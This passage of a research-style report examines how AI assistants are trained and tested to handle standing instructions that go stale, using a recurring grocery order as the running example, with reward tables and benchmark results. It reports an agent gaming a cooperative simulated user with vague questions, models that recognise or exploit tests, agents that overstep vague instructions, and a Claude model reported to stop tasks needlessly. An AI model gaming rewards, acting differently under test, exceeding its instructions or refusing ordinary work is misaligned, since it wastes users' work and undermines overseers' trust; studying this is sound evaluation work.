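A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same repeated tasks, changing the user's circumstances during training for only one copy, and then compare the two on new tasks.

### Training on histories that change

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Task-oriented Agent*, trained models on tasks that span days or weeks of simulated time. In one example, a user wants a direct business-class flight from Tokyo to Shenzhen for at most $1,200. The available flights cost more, so the agent sets a reminder. Four days later a fare falls to $1,190, and the agent tells the user. The user replies that a business partner is coming too, so they now need two seats on a flight a day earlier. The agent has to replace the old condition with the new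 one, then stay silent when the next update contains no suitable flight.

At each turn, the agent chooses one of seven actions: look up current information, set a reminder, follow up with the user, keep silent, mark the task complete, mark it failed, or simply reply. Shi and colleagues created the training conversations in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 invents a user, a need, an obstacle such as a high price, and later updates. In complex cases it also invents a change in what the user wants.
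2. Copies of GPT-4.1 play the user and the agent, while other copies score each message out of 100. Only messages that score at least 75 stay in the conversation.
3. The conversation splits into two versions. In one, the latest update meets the user's needs and the agent should speak up. In the other, it doesn't, and the agent should keep silent.

This produced 1,052 training cases about shopping, job hunting and flights, including 261 in which the user's needs changed. The 216 test cases were about cars, homes and tickets, and the user's needs changed in 54 of them.

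On those 54 cases, about two hours of fine-tuning raised the success rate of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B from 17% to 85%. Claude Sonnet 4, the best commercial model in the test, scored 72%. The difference is only seven cases, and the test also measured whether models could follow a strict output format. Gemini 3 Pro failed mainly because it didn't follow that format.

The simulated user always announces the change right after the agent gets in touch, so the models never have to notice it themselves. The STALE tests showed that noticing a change is difficult.

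The training may even teach the agent to keep working on tasks the user no longer needs, because the agent must not mark a task complete until the user explicitly says their needs have been met. If someone asks for help finding a flat, then signs a lease and forgets to mention it, under these rules the agent should keep looking. None of the seven actions is meant for asking whether the user still wants the task done.

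Splitting each conversation into two versions is worth copying, though. For example, a child in a grocery history could move out to go to university in one version, and in the other visit the same university for an open day and come home for dinner. An assistant that had learned to react to any mention of a university would fail the second version.

### Rewarding useful questions

Li and colleagues also tried a richer reward for their model, which they call CIGAsk. It has three parts:

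- **The final answer** earns between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its words match the correct answer.
- **A question** earns more if the user's reply is informative. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the reply, and the reward grows with the difference.
- **The decision to ask** earns 0.3 if the request was ambiguous and costs 0.3 if it was clear. Failing to ask about an ambiguous request also costs 0.3, while answering a clear one directly earns nothing extra.

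| Version of the model | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, told to ask every time | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Original, free to choose | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Rewarded for the final answer only | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Also rewarded for informative questions | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Also rewarded or penalised for the decision to ask | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

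The reward for the decision to ask had the largest effect on how often the model asked. But asking a question on 26% of clear requests would be far too often for a weekly order. If 1% of the order's runs were stale and the model judged them as well as it judged these requests, only about one question in 30 would concern a stale run. Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

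Developers can also limit the number of questions an assistant may ask instead of penalizing each one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) removed up to 15 details from descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% before training. It did no better than the original model when it couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

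However, the model had not learned when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer than there were missing details and recovered less of the missing information. This isn't surprising, because the number of questions was always set for it during training.

M R and colleagues then tested the model with 76 people in 456 sessions. The trained model helped them match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. People could end the questioning whenever they liked, so they judged when to stop, which the model could not do.

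### Simulated users who are too helpful

Most simulated users are more cooperative than real people, and models can learn to exploit this. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent learned to keep asking vague questions, such as whether the user had anything to add. The simulated user revealed another part of its hidden goal each time, so the agent earned a high reward without learning to ask specific questions.

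Training with more difficult simulated users doesn't necessarily help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tried several ways of training agents with users who leave out information, and none worked better for such users than training with ideal users. M R and colleagues found no clear benefit from training agents with impatient users, even when the agents were tested with impatient users.

When assistants are trained to handle standing instructions, a simulated parent should sometimes reply on Saturday, after the groceries have arrived, or tap "yes" without reading. Given these results, developers would still have to check that this training worked better than the simpler kind.

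### A clear instruction can still be stale

Nearly all of this evidence is about clarifying questions within one task, where the assistant asks for something the user left out and the user is usually there to answer. The standing instruction "Order the usual groceries for four" was complete and correct when the parent wrote it, and the assistant has to doubt it only because of something that happened later.

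Training a model to clarify ambiguous requests could make it worse at handling stale ones. CIGAsk is penalized 0.3 for asking about a clear request. If labellers looked only at the wording, they would mark a weekly grocery order as clear every time, and the model would learn not to ask about it. They would need to label the instruction together with the user's circumstances on the day it runs.

Shi and colleagues study something closer to a recurring task, because their agent keeps a goal over simulated weeks and changes it when told. But the agent repeatedly looks for one suitable flight, whereas the grocery assistant spends money every Friday. Their results don't show whether training can teach an assistant to notice, in week 40, that an order no longer suits the household.

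### A reward for one Friday

Suppose a developer simulates thousands of Fridays and knows for each one whether the grocery order is stale. The reward could use the earlier figures of £90 for food wasted on an absent family and £2 for an unnecessary question:

| | The order is still right | The order is stale |
|---|---|---|
| Place the order | 0 | −90 |
| Ask first | −2 | 0 |

As in the earlier calculation, the assistant does better by asking when the chance that the order is stale is above about 2.2%. In general, if the penalty is s for running a stale order and n for asking a needless question, the threshold is n/(n + s).

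Now suppose that 90% of weeks look ordinary, with a 1% chance that the order is stale. Another 8% contain a faint hint, which raises the chance to 10%, and the remaining 2% contain strong evidence, which raises it to 60%. With the £90 penalty unchanged, the price of a needless question determines what the assistant learns:

| Penalty for a needless question | Asks when p is above | What the assistant learns |
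|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 0.6% | To ask every week |
| £2 | 2.2% | To ask after any hint, in 10% of weeks |
| £30 | 25% | To ask only on strong evidence, in 2% of weeks |
| £200 | 69% | Never to ask |

A reward for completion can also stop the assistant from asking. Suppose the developer adds £100 for every order placed, whether or not anyone needs the food. A stale order then earns £10 overall, while asking about it earns nothing, so the assistant does best by ordering even when it is certain the family is away.

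The training cases matter as much as the penalties. If no simulated order is ever stale, even a tiny penalty for needless questions will teach the assistant never to ask, however large the penalty for carrying out a stale one. Ordinary training may discourage questions for the same reason.

Training on too many changes causes the opposite problem, an assistant that asks too often. The user's needs changed in about a quarter of Shi and colleagues' training cases, compared with about 3% of Fridays in this example. If a quarter of the simulated orders were stale, the order would be stale in about 10% of ordinary-looking weeks, and the assistant would learn to ask every week. Developers may need many examples of change to train the model, but they should then adjust the reward or finish training on cases in realistic proportions.

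If the assistant can also pause orders, the reward has to penalise pausing one that the family wanted, or the assistant will learn to pause everything. The penalty for asking a question should increase when the user has recently answered several others. The reward should also cover a whole simulated year, because a correction in September prevents waste until the following summer.

### Teaching the reasons

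No set of training cases can include every standing instruction, so developers want what an assistant learns from instructions about groceries to carry over to those about rent and sales reports. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining the reasons for an action can help training carry over in this way. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation to misbehave, but this reduced its misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%.

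The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and leaving final decisions to humans, and removed those instructions before training. In these examples, the assistant took the same kind of action but more often explained the values behind it. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

An even more efficient dataset contained conversations in which users sought advice about their own ethical dilemmas. It worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times its size, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% when Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution as a final step, and 19% without that step.

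A similar dataset for standing instructions could include someone who is watering a neighbour's garden and hears that the neighbour has come home early. The assistant would explain that the request depended on the neighbour being away, that a quick message would settle the matter, and that the plants still need water until the neighbour replies. Examples like this might teach more than another thousand grocery orders, but that hasn't been tested. Blackmail is also easier to recognise as wrong than a grocery order for one person too many, and an assistant can't apply its reasons to a change it hasn't noticed.

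Explanations may also affect what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the rules for their behaviour before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which rules the documents described. Similarly, examples of an assistant mentioning that a standing order is still for four people could teach a model either to save the user money or to leave decisions to the user. Only the second lesson would stop it from cancelling things on its own.

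Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This partly agrees with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like cases improved test results much more than behaviour elsewhere. Their better methods worked on a handful of severe faults, mostly in older models. So a developer who has taught an assistant to question grocery orders shouldn't assume it will also question a rent payment.

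### When an assistant stops too often

By late May 2026, some Claude Code users were complaining about the opposite fault, according to an unsigned article, *Claude Opus Is Stopping Mid-Task and Asking If It Should Quit*. They said Claude Opus 4.7 interrupted long programming tasks at seemingly random points to ask "should we stop here?" and sometimes offered a list of options that included pausing and continuing later. The article names no users and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

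The article suggests, as a guess, that Anthropic trained the model to confirm before significant actions and overdid it. Anthropic had not commented when the article appeared. If the guess is right, the model learned something like the top row of the penalty table, where the penalty for asking is too small. That would also show that newer training doesn't always favour carrying on.

"Should we stop here?" is a poor question even when stopping might be sensible, because it gives the user no new information for the decision. If the user just says "carry on", the model would earn little for asking under a reward like CIGAsk's, which depends on how much the user's reply improves the result.

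The most reliable workaround in the article was to tell Claude at the start to finish the whole task without asking for confirmation, which helped some of the time. That instruction is reasonable for a programming session that ends the same afternoon. But as a standing instruction, it would still apply a year later, even if the landlord's bank details had changed and the assistant ought to ask.

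## How can this behaviour be tested?

A test of scheduled tasks can easily reward an assistant for repeating a task the user no longer needs. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a system that records how an agent carries out a periodic task and then replays the same steps on every run. The system's 99% success rate measures how reliably it repeats the correct steps, so it could score just as well while placing a weekly grocery order for a family that has moved away.

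To test how an assistant handles an outdated instruction, researchers have to change the user's circumstances while keeping the instruction the same. No published benchmark seems to do exactly this for recurring instructions, but several test part of the problem.

### Does the agent ask when it should?

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents consult the user during everyday tasks in nine simulated apps, including shopping, email and payments. The researchers took tasks that an agent could complete alone and changed them so that the agent needed something from the user. Some requests became ambiguous, such as returning "the shirt I bought last week" when the user had bought several. Others became impossible or included a condition, such as checking with the user if a price had gone up. A language model played the user and gave the missing information only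 when the agent asked.

The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the 516 tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% when it had to ask for the information it needed, and on 78.1% when it received that information at the start. Most of its failures when it had to ask therefore came from not getting that information.

However, every task in AppWorld-UL requires at least one question, and the main score doesn't penalise extra ones. Chen and colleagues left out a penalty because an agent may have good reasons to ask something they hadn't thought of. But this means an assistant could question every grocery order without losing marks, even though nothing has changed in most weeks.

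In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when an instruction is vague. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 routine software jobs, such as deleting old copies of code, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action and its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked without anyone approving their actions.

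Depending on the model and software, agents acted in 48% to 83% of runs. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, or in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. 67.9% of actions were safe when the instruction named the target exactly, compared with 8.6% when the target was described most vaguely.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An assistant with the same habit would be no more careful with a rent payment than with a news digest.

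The software around the model also mattered. The same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but in 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. A test of standing instructions should therefore cover the whole product, including its scheduler and how it contacts the user. Ji and colleagues used several small or older models, so their exact rates are weak evidence of how the best current assistants behave.

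UnderSpecBench leaves out uncertainty about time, so none of its instructions has gone out of date. But its method can be adapted to test stale instructions. Ji and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the surroundings fixed, and a test of stale instructions should do the opposite.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a scheduled run, because its agents must eventually act without the user. Its benchmark, ATRBench, has 20 simulated users with 284 hidden standing rules between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agent first helps each user with ordinary tasks and can ask about their preferences. The user then goes offline, and the agent must handle new tasks alone, such as an invitation to a crowded event. Each later task depends on one hidden rule, and a sensible agent that didn't know the rule would probably do something other than what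 it requires.

Without help, the eight models got 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks right. Having the relevant rule raised their accuracy by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points. Prompting them to ask about standing rules produced at most 15.5% of that gain. When Wu and colleagues told the models to ask one such question in every session, seven of the eight mostly did, but at most about one question in ten uncovered a hidden rule.

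An assistant helping a parent set up a grocery order has a similar problem, because it must guess which unstated assumptions will matter later. But the rules in ATRBench never change, so an agent that learned a rule once and followed it forever would get full marks. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents learn preferences, but not whether they notice when a preference no longer applies.

### Does it keep up with changes?

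*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) is the benchmark that most closely matches a set of recurring tasks. It adapts Virtual Week, a psychological test in which people have to remember to do things at the right moment during a simulated week. At each of 80 steps, the agent chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any of its tasks is due, such as taking asthma medicine at 21:00. Eleven updates during the week cancel, reschedule or otherwise alter a task.

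Agents completed the most updated tasks correctly, an average of 47.2% across eight models, when they were reminded every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking for news. But they also took 489 wrong actions with these reminders, compared with 199 without them. When agents could choose whether to have reminders, they completed 44.4% of the updated tasks correctly and took 178 wrong actions, which gave the best overall score.

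Agents did much worse when they had to look for the cue themselves, for example by checking their email. No set-up got more than about 17% of those tasks right. PM-Bench's updates explicitly reschedule or cancel tasks, so it doesn't test whether agents can infer a change from indirect signs.

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ReScopeBench, a benchmark of 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces. Agents keep notes from one task to the next. At 26 points, something changes without announcement while related facts stay the same. For example, a delivery folder might move while the delivery policy remains in force. Agents have a limited budget, so they can't recheck everything before each task.

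The 20 models included several of the best current ones. The top model, Gemini 4 Argon, had recorded only 37.63% of the necessary updates after the first task affected by a change. In a subset of cases where the agents had known the old facts, they had recorded 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. They kept about 90% of the related facts that were still true.

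Measuring corrections and retained facts separately is a good idea for standing instructions too. An assistant that cancelled every instruction after the user moved house would catch all the stale ones, but also lose those the user still needed. ReScopeBench doesn't directly test whether an assistant cancels the right instructions, because its users still want every task done after the surroundings have changed.

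In two other tests, agents missed changes or followed outdated guidance. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave identical assessments before and after a change in 36.3% of eligible episodes. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) compared coding agents whose instructions contained an outdated line with agents given a corrected version. Agents followed the outdated line in two of three cases, a test command and a procedure, but none followed it in the third, a location. The instructions were otherwise matched, so the difference in behaviour could be traced to the outdated line.

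### Does it set a task aside?

In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) studied whether agents change course as a situation gets worse. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 twelve healthcare tasks, such as registering a patient in an emergency department. Each situation worsened in three stages, with new problems affecting the technology, the patient and the staffing. They ran each task five times with each model, producing 120 sequences.

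In the first stage, 5 of the 120 plans changed, suspended or replaced the original task, compared with 115 in the last stage. All 120 final plans involved human help, but only 62 made a specific request to an identifiable person or team. An assistant that pauses a grocery order should likewise tell someone what it has paused and what decision it needs.

The models wrote plans without using tools. The scenarios also spelled out each new problem, and every situation got worse, so an agent that abandoned its task at the first sign of trouble could produce similar figures in the last stage. Bai and colleagues recorded whether a plan changed the task but did not assess whether the change was right.

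### What real use shows

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in real use of Claude Code, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also let it work without approval more often. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong. Stepping in works less well for a grocery order that goes through while the parent is asleep.

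These figures measure how often Claude asks, but not whether it asks at the right time. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, which leaves little time for a user's circumstances to change. Even so, about 5% of interruptions happened because the user wanted to change the requirements.

A company that runs scheduled tasks could collect more useful data from how its users respond. If a user cancels or edits an instruction just after a run, that run may have been stale. If they answer "no change" when the assistant asks whether their circumstances have changed, the question was probably unnecessary. But neither measure would include a user who never notices a stale run, such as one that orders too much food, so field data would probably undercount stale runs.

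### A test with four versions

The missing test would give each standing instruction four histories. Suppose an assistant has placed a family's Friday grocery order for several months. The four versions differ only in what happens during the last week:

| Version | What happens before Friday | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| No change | An ordinary week | Place the order |
| Irrelevant change | One parent flies to Lisbon on Monday and returns on Wednesday | Place the order |
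| Relevant change | The whole family flies to Lisbon on Thursday for two weeks | Ask before the shop's deadline, or hold the order and tell the parent |
| Relevant change, user unreachable | The family takes the same trip, and nobody answers messages | Hold two orders, then resume |

The irrelevant change should look as much like the relevant one as possible. Otherwise, an assistant could pass by reacting to every email from an airline. The STALE benchmark can't detect this kind of overreaction.

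The fourth version could also reveal the answer. If users are unreachable only after a relevant change, an assistant can learn to treat a lack of reply as a sign of one. Some users should therefore be unreachable in ordinary weeks too. The test should also include instructions that the assistant ought to continue when nobody answers, such as a grocery order that still feeds three people while the fourth member of the family is in hospital. An assistant that paused whenever it got no reply would then fail some cases.

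Testers could repeat each test that involves a relevant change, this time telling the assistant about the change directly. If the assistant responds well only when told, its problem is noticing changes, but if it still responds badly, it has trouble deciding what to do. Wu and colleagues used a similar check to select tasks for ATRBench, keeping a task only if agents that knew the hidden rule usually passed and agents that did not know it usually failed.

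The test needs three scores. The first is the share of stale runs that the assistant carries out unchanged when it should have paused them or asked the user. The second is the share of valid runs that it interrupts needlessly. The third is the harm those needless interruptions cause, because the second score counts an unnecessary question about groceries the same as a cancelled insulin delivery.

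A pause should count as correct only if the assistant also has a plan for ending it. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes test cases with a similar rule. An agent waiting for essential information must hold the action and record what would restart it, the deadline, and what happens if the deadline passes. If someone has withdrawn the agent's permission, it must refuse to act. Rules like these could make a human judge unnecessary for the simpler cases in the four-version test.

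### Why both error rates matter

Suppose 2% of runs follow a relevant change, and an assistant pauses 90% of those runs and 10% of the rest. In 1,000 runs, it pauses 18 of the 20 that follow a change and 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 116 pauses, or about 16%, are justified.

Catching all 20 stale runs would raise that figure only to 17%. Reducing the false alarms helps much more:

| Share of valid runs paused | Needless pauses in 1,000 runs | Share of pauses that are justified |
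|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 16% |
| 5% | 49 | 27% |
| 1% | About 10 | 65% |
| 0.2% | About 2 | 90% |

A single accuracy score would not show all this. An assistant that never checks anything handles 980 of the 1,000 runs correctly, or 98%. The assistant that catches 90% of stale runs handles only 900 correctly, mostly because it pauses needlessly in 98 runs.

The costs can reverse that ranking. On the earlier figures, a stale order wastes £90, skipping an order the family wanted costs £30, and a question costs £2. The assistant that never checks wastes £1,800 over 1,000 runs. The other assistant's total is £412 if it asks a question each time it suspects a change and the parent always answers in time, but £3,120 if it skips those orders without asking. Its two error rates are the same in both cases, so the test also has to record what the assistant does when it suspects a change.

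The mix of test cases can make an assistant look better than it is. If the four versions appear in equal numbers, half the cases contain a relevant change. The assistant that pauses 10% of valid runs would appear to be right in 90% of its pauses, instead of 16%. Researchers should publish both error rates and recalculate the share of justified pauses using a realistic rate of change.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes many ordinary weeks. To be 95% confident that an assistant interrupts fewer than 1% of valid runs, researchers would need about 300 independent valid runs with no false alarms.

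### Simulating months of ordinary life

Waiting a year for a child to leave home is impractical, so a test has to simulate the passing of time. *ClawMark* (2026) does this for office work, with 100 tasks that each cover two to six simulated working days. Between days, the software moves the clock forward, adds emails and files, and changes calendar entries and spreadsheets. A grocery test could move the clock from one Friday to the next in the same way.

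Keeping an agent active while it waits is expensive. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that watch websites for an event, such as a new job advert. On tasks stretched from 10 minutes to 40, a GPT-5.4 agent that checked at fixed intervals cost $4.65 and completed 56% of them. The agent cost $0.48 and completed 69% when it had a tool that waited for a relevant change on the page.

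Even if the simulation skips from one Friday to the next, testing 100 instructions in four versions over a full year would take 20,800 runs. If the change comes in week 40, the four versions can share the first 39 weeks and then split. Each instruction would then need 91 runs instead of 208, for a total of 9,100. The simulated inbox should still include plenty of dull emails from the skipped days, or the assistant will find the important one too easily.

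### Users who disagree

Some cases have no single right answer. Bai and colleagues identified five dilemmas in their healthcare tasks, including when to keep trying and when asking for help only moves the work to someone else. They concluded that no universal rule could resolve them and that the people affected should set the limits.

Personal routines raise similar disagreements. In a test case described by Xiong and colleagues, a user who is normally asleep by 10:30 p.m. takes an evening job and starts getting home around 12:30 or 1 a.m. If an assistant sends that user a bedtime reminder every night at 10 p.m., it could move the reminder, pause it on working nights or ask the user. Sensible people would probably disagree about which is best.

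Researchers could show each scenario to a group of people with similar standing instructions, and mark the assistant strictly only where nearly all of them agree on what it should do. In the other scenarios, they could give the simulated user a preference that the assistant can read, such as "only ask me if more than £20 is at stake". The test would measure how well the assistant follows that user's preference, without assuming that everyone shares it.

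### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would with a real order. Simulations often contain clues that they are not real. In SentinelBench, for example, the user is called Chris Taylor, has an email address at mymicromail.com, and uses apps called MicroMail and MicroHood.

Agents could also exploit the structure of a test. Maldaner and colleagues realised that an agent could pass many of their 10-minute tasks by always reporting the event just before time ran out. They therefore designed 20 of the 100 tasks so that the event never happens, and an agent passes these only by watching until the end. The no-change version of the grocery test similarly exposes an assistant that becomes suspicious of everything, because it will interrupt more ordinary orders.

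Researchers could also test the assistant on users' real standing instructions. With the user's consent, a copy of the assistant would decide what it would do before each run, while the normal system carried on as usual. Researchers could later ask the user whether the run had been right. This would avoid the need for an artificial household, but it would expose private data to more people. It would also be slow, because if 2% of runs followed a relevant change, 1,000 runs would include only about 20 stale ones.

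### Harm that appears late

A test that ends after the first affected run misses much of the harm. Surplus food for a child who has left home costs little in the first week but adds up over a year. ReScopeBench's results also suggest that assistants could rank differently over a longer period. GPT-6 Astra came tenth for the updates it recorded after the first affected task, but second for how soon it had everything correct. The grocery test should therefore continue for several months after the change and measure the total loss.

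Running a simulated test for longer won't reliably reveal rare disasters. Suppose an assistant wrongly cancels a family's home insurance, and a serious fire has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. In 999 simulated years out of 1,000, the cancellation appears to do no harm. If a fire would cost £200,000, the test should count the average loss of £200 against the assistant for each year without cover, whether or not the simulated house burns down.
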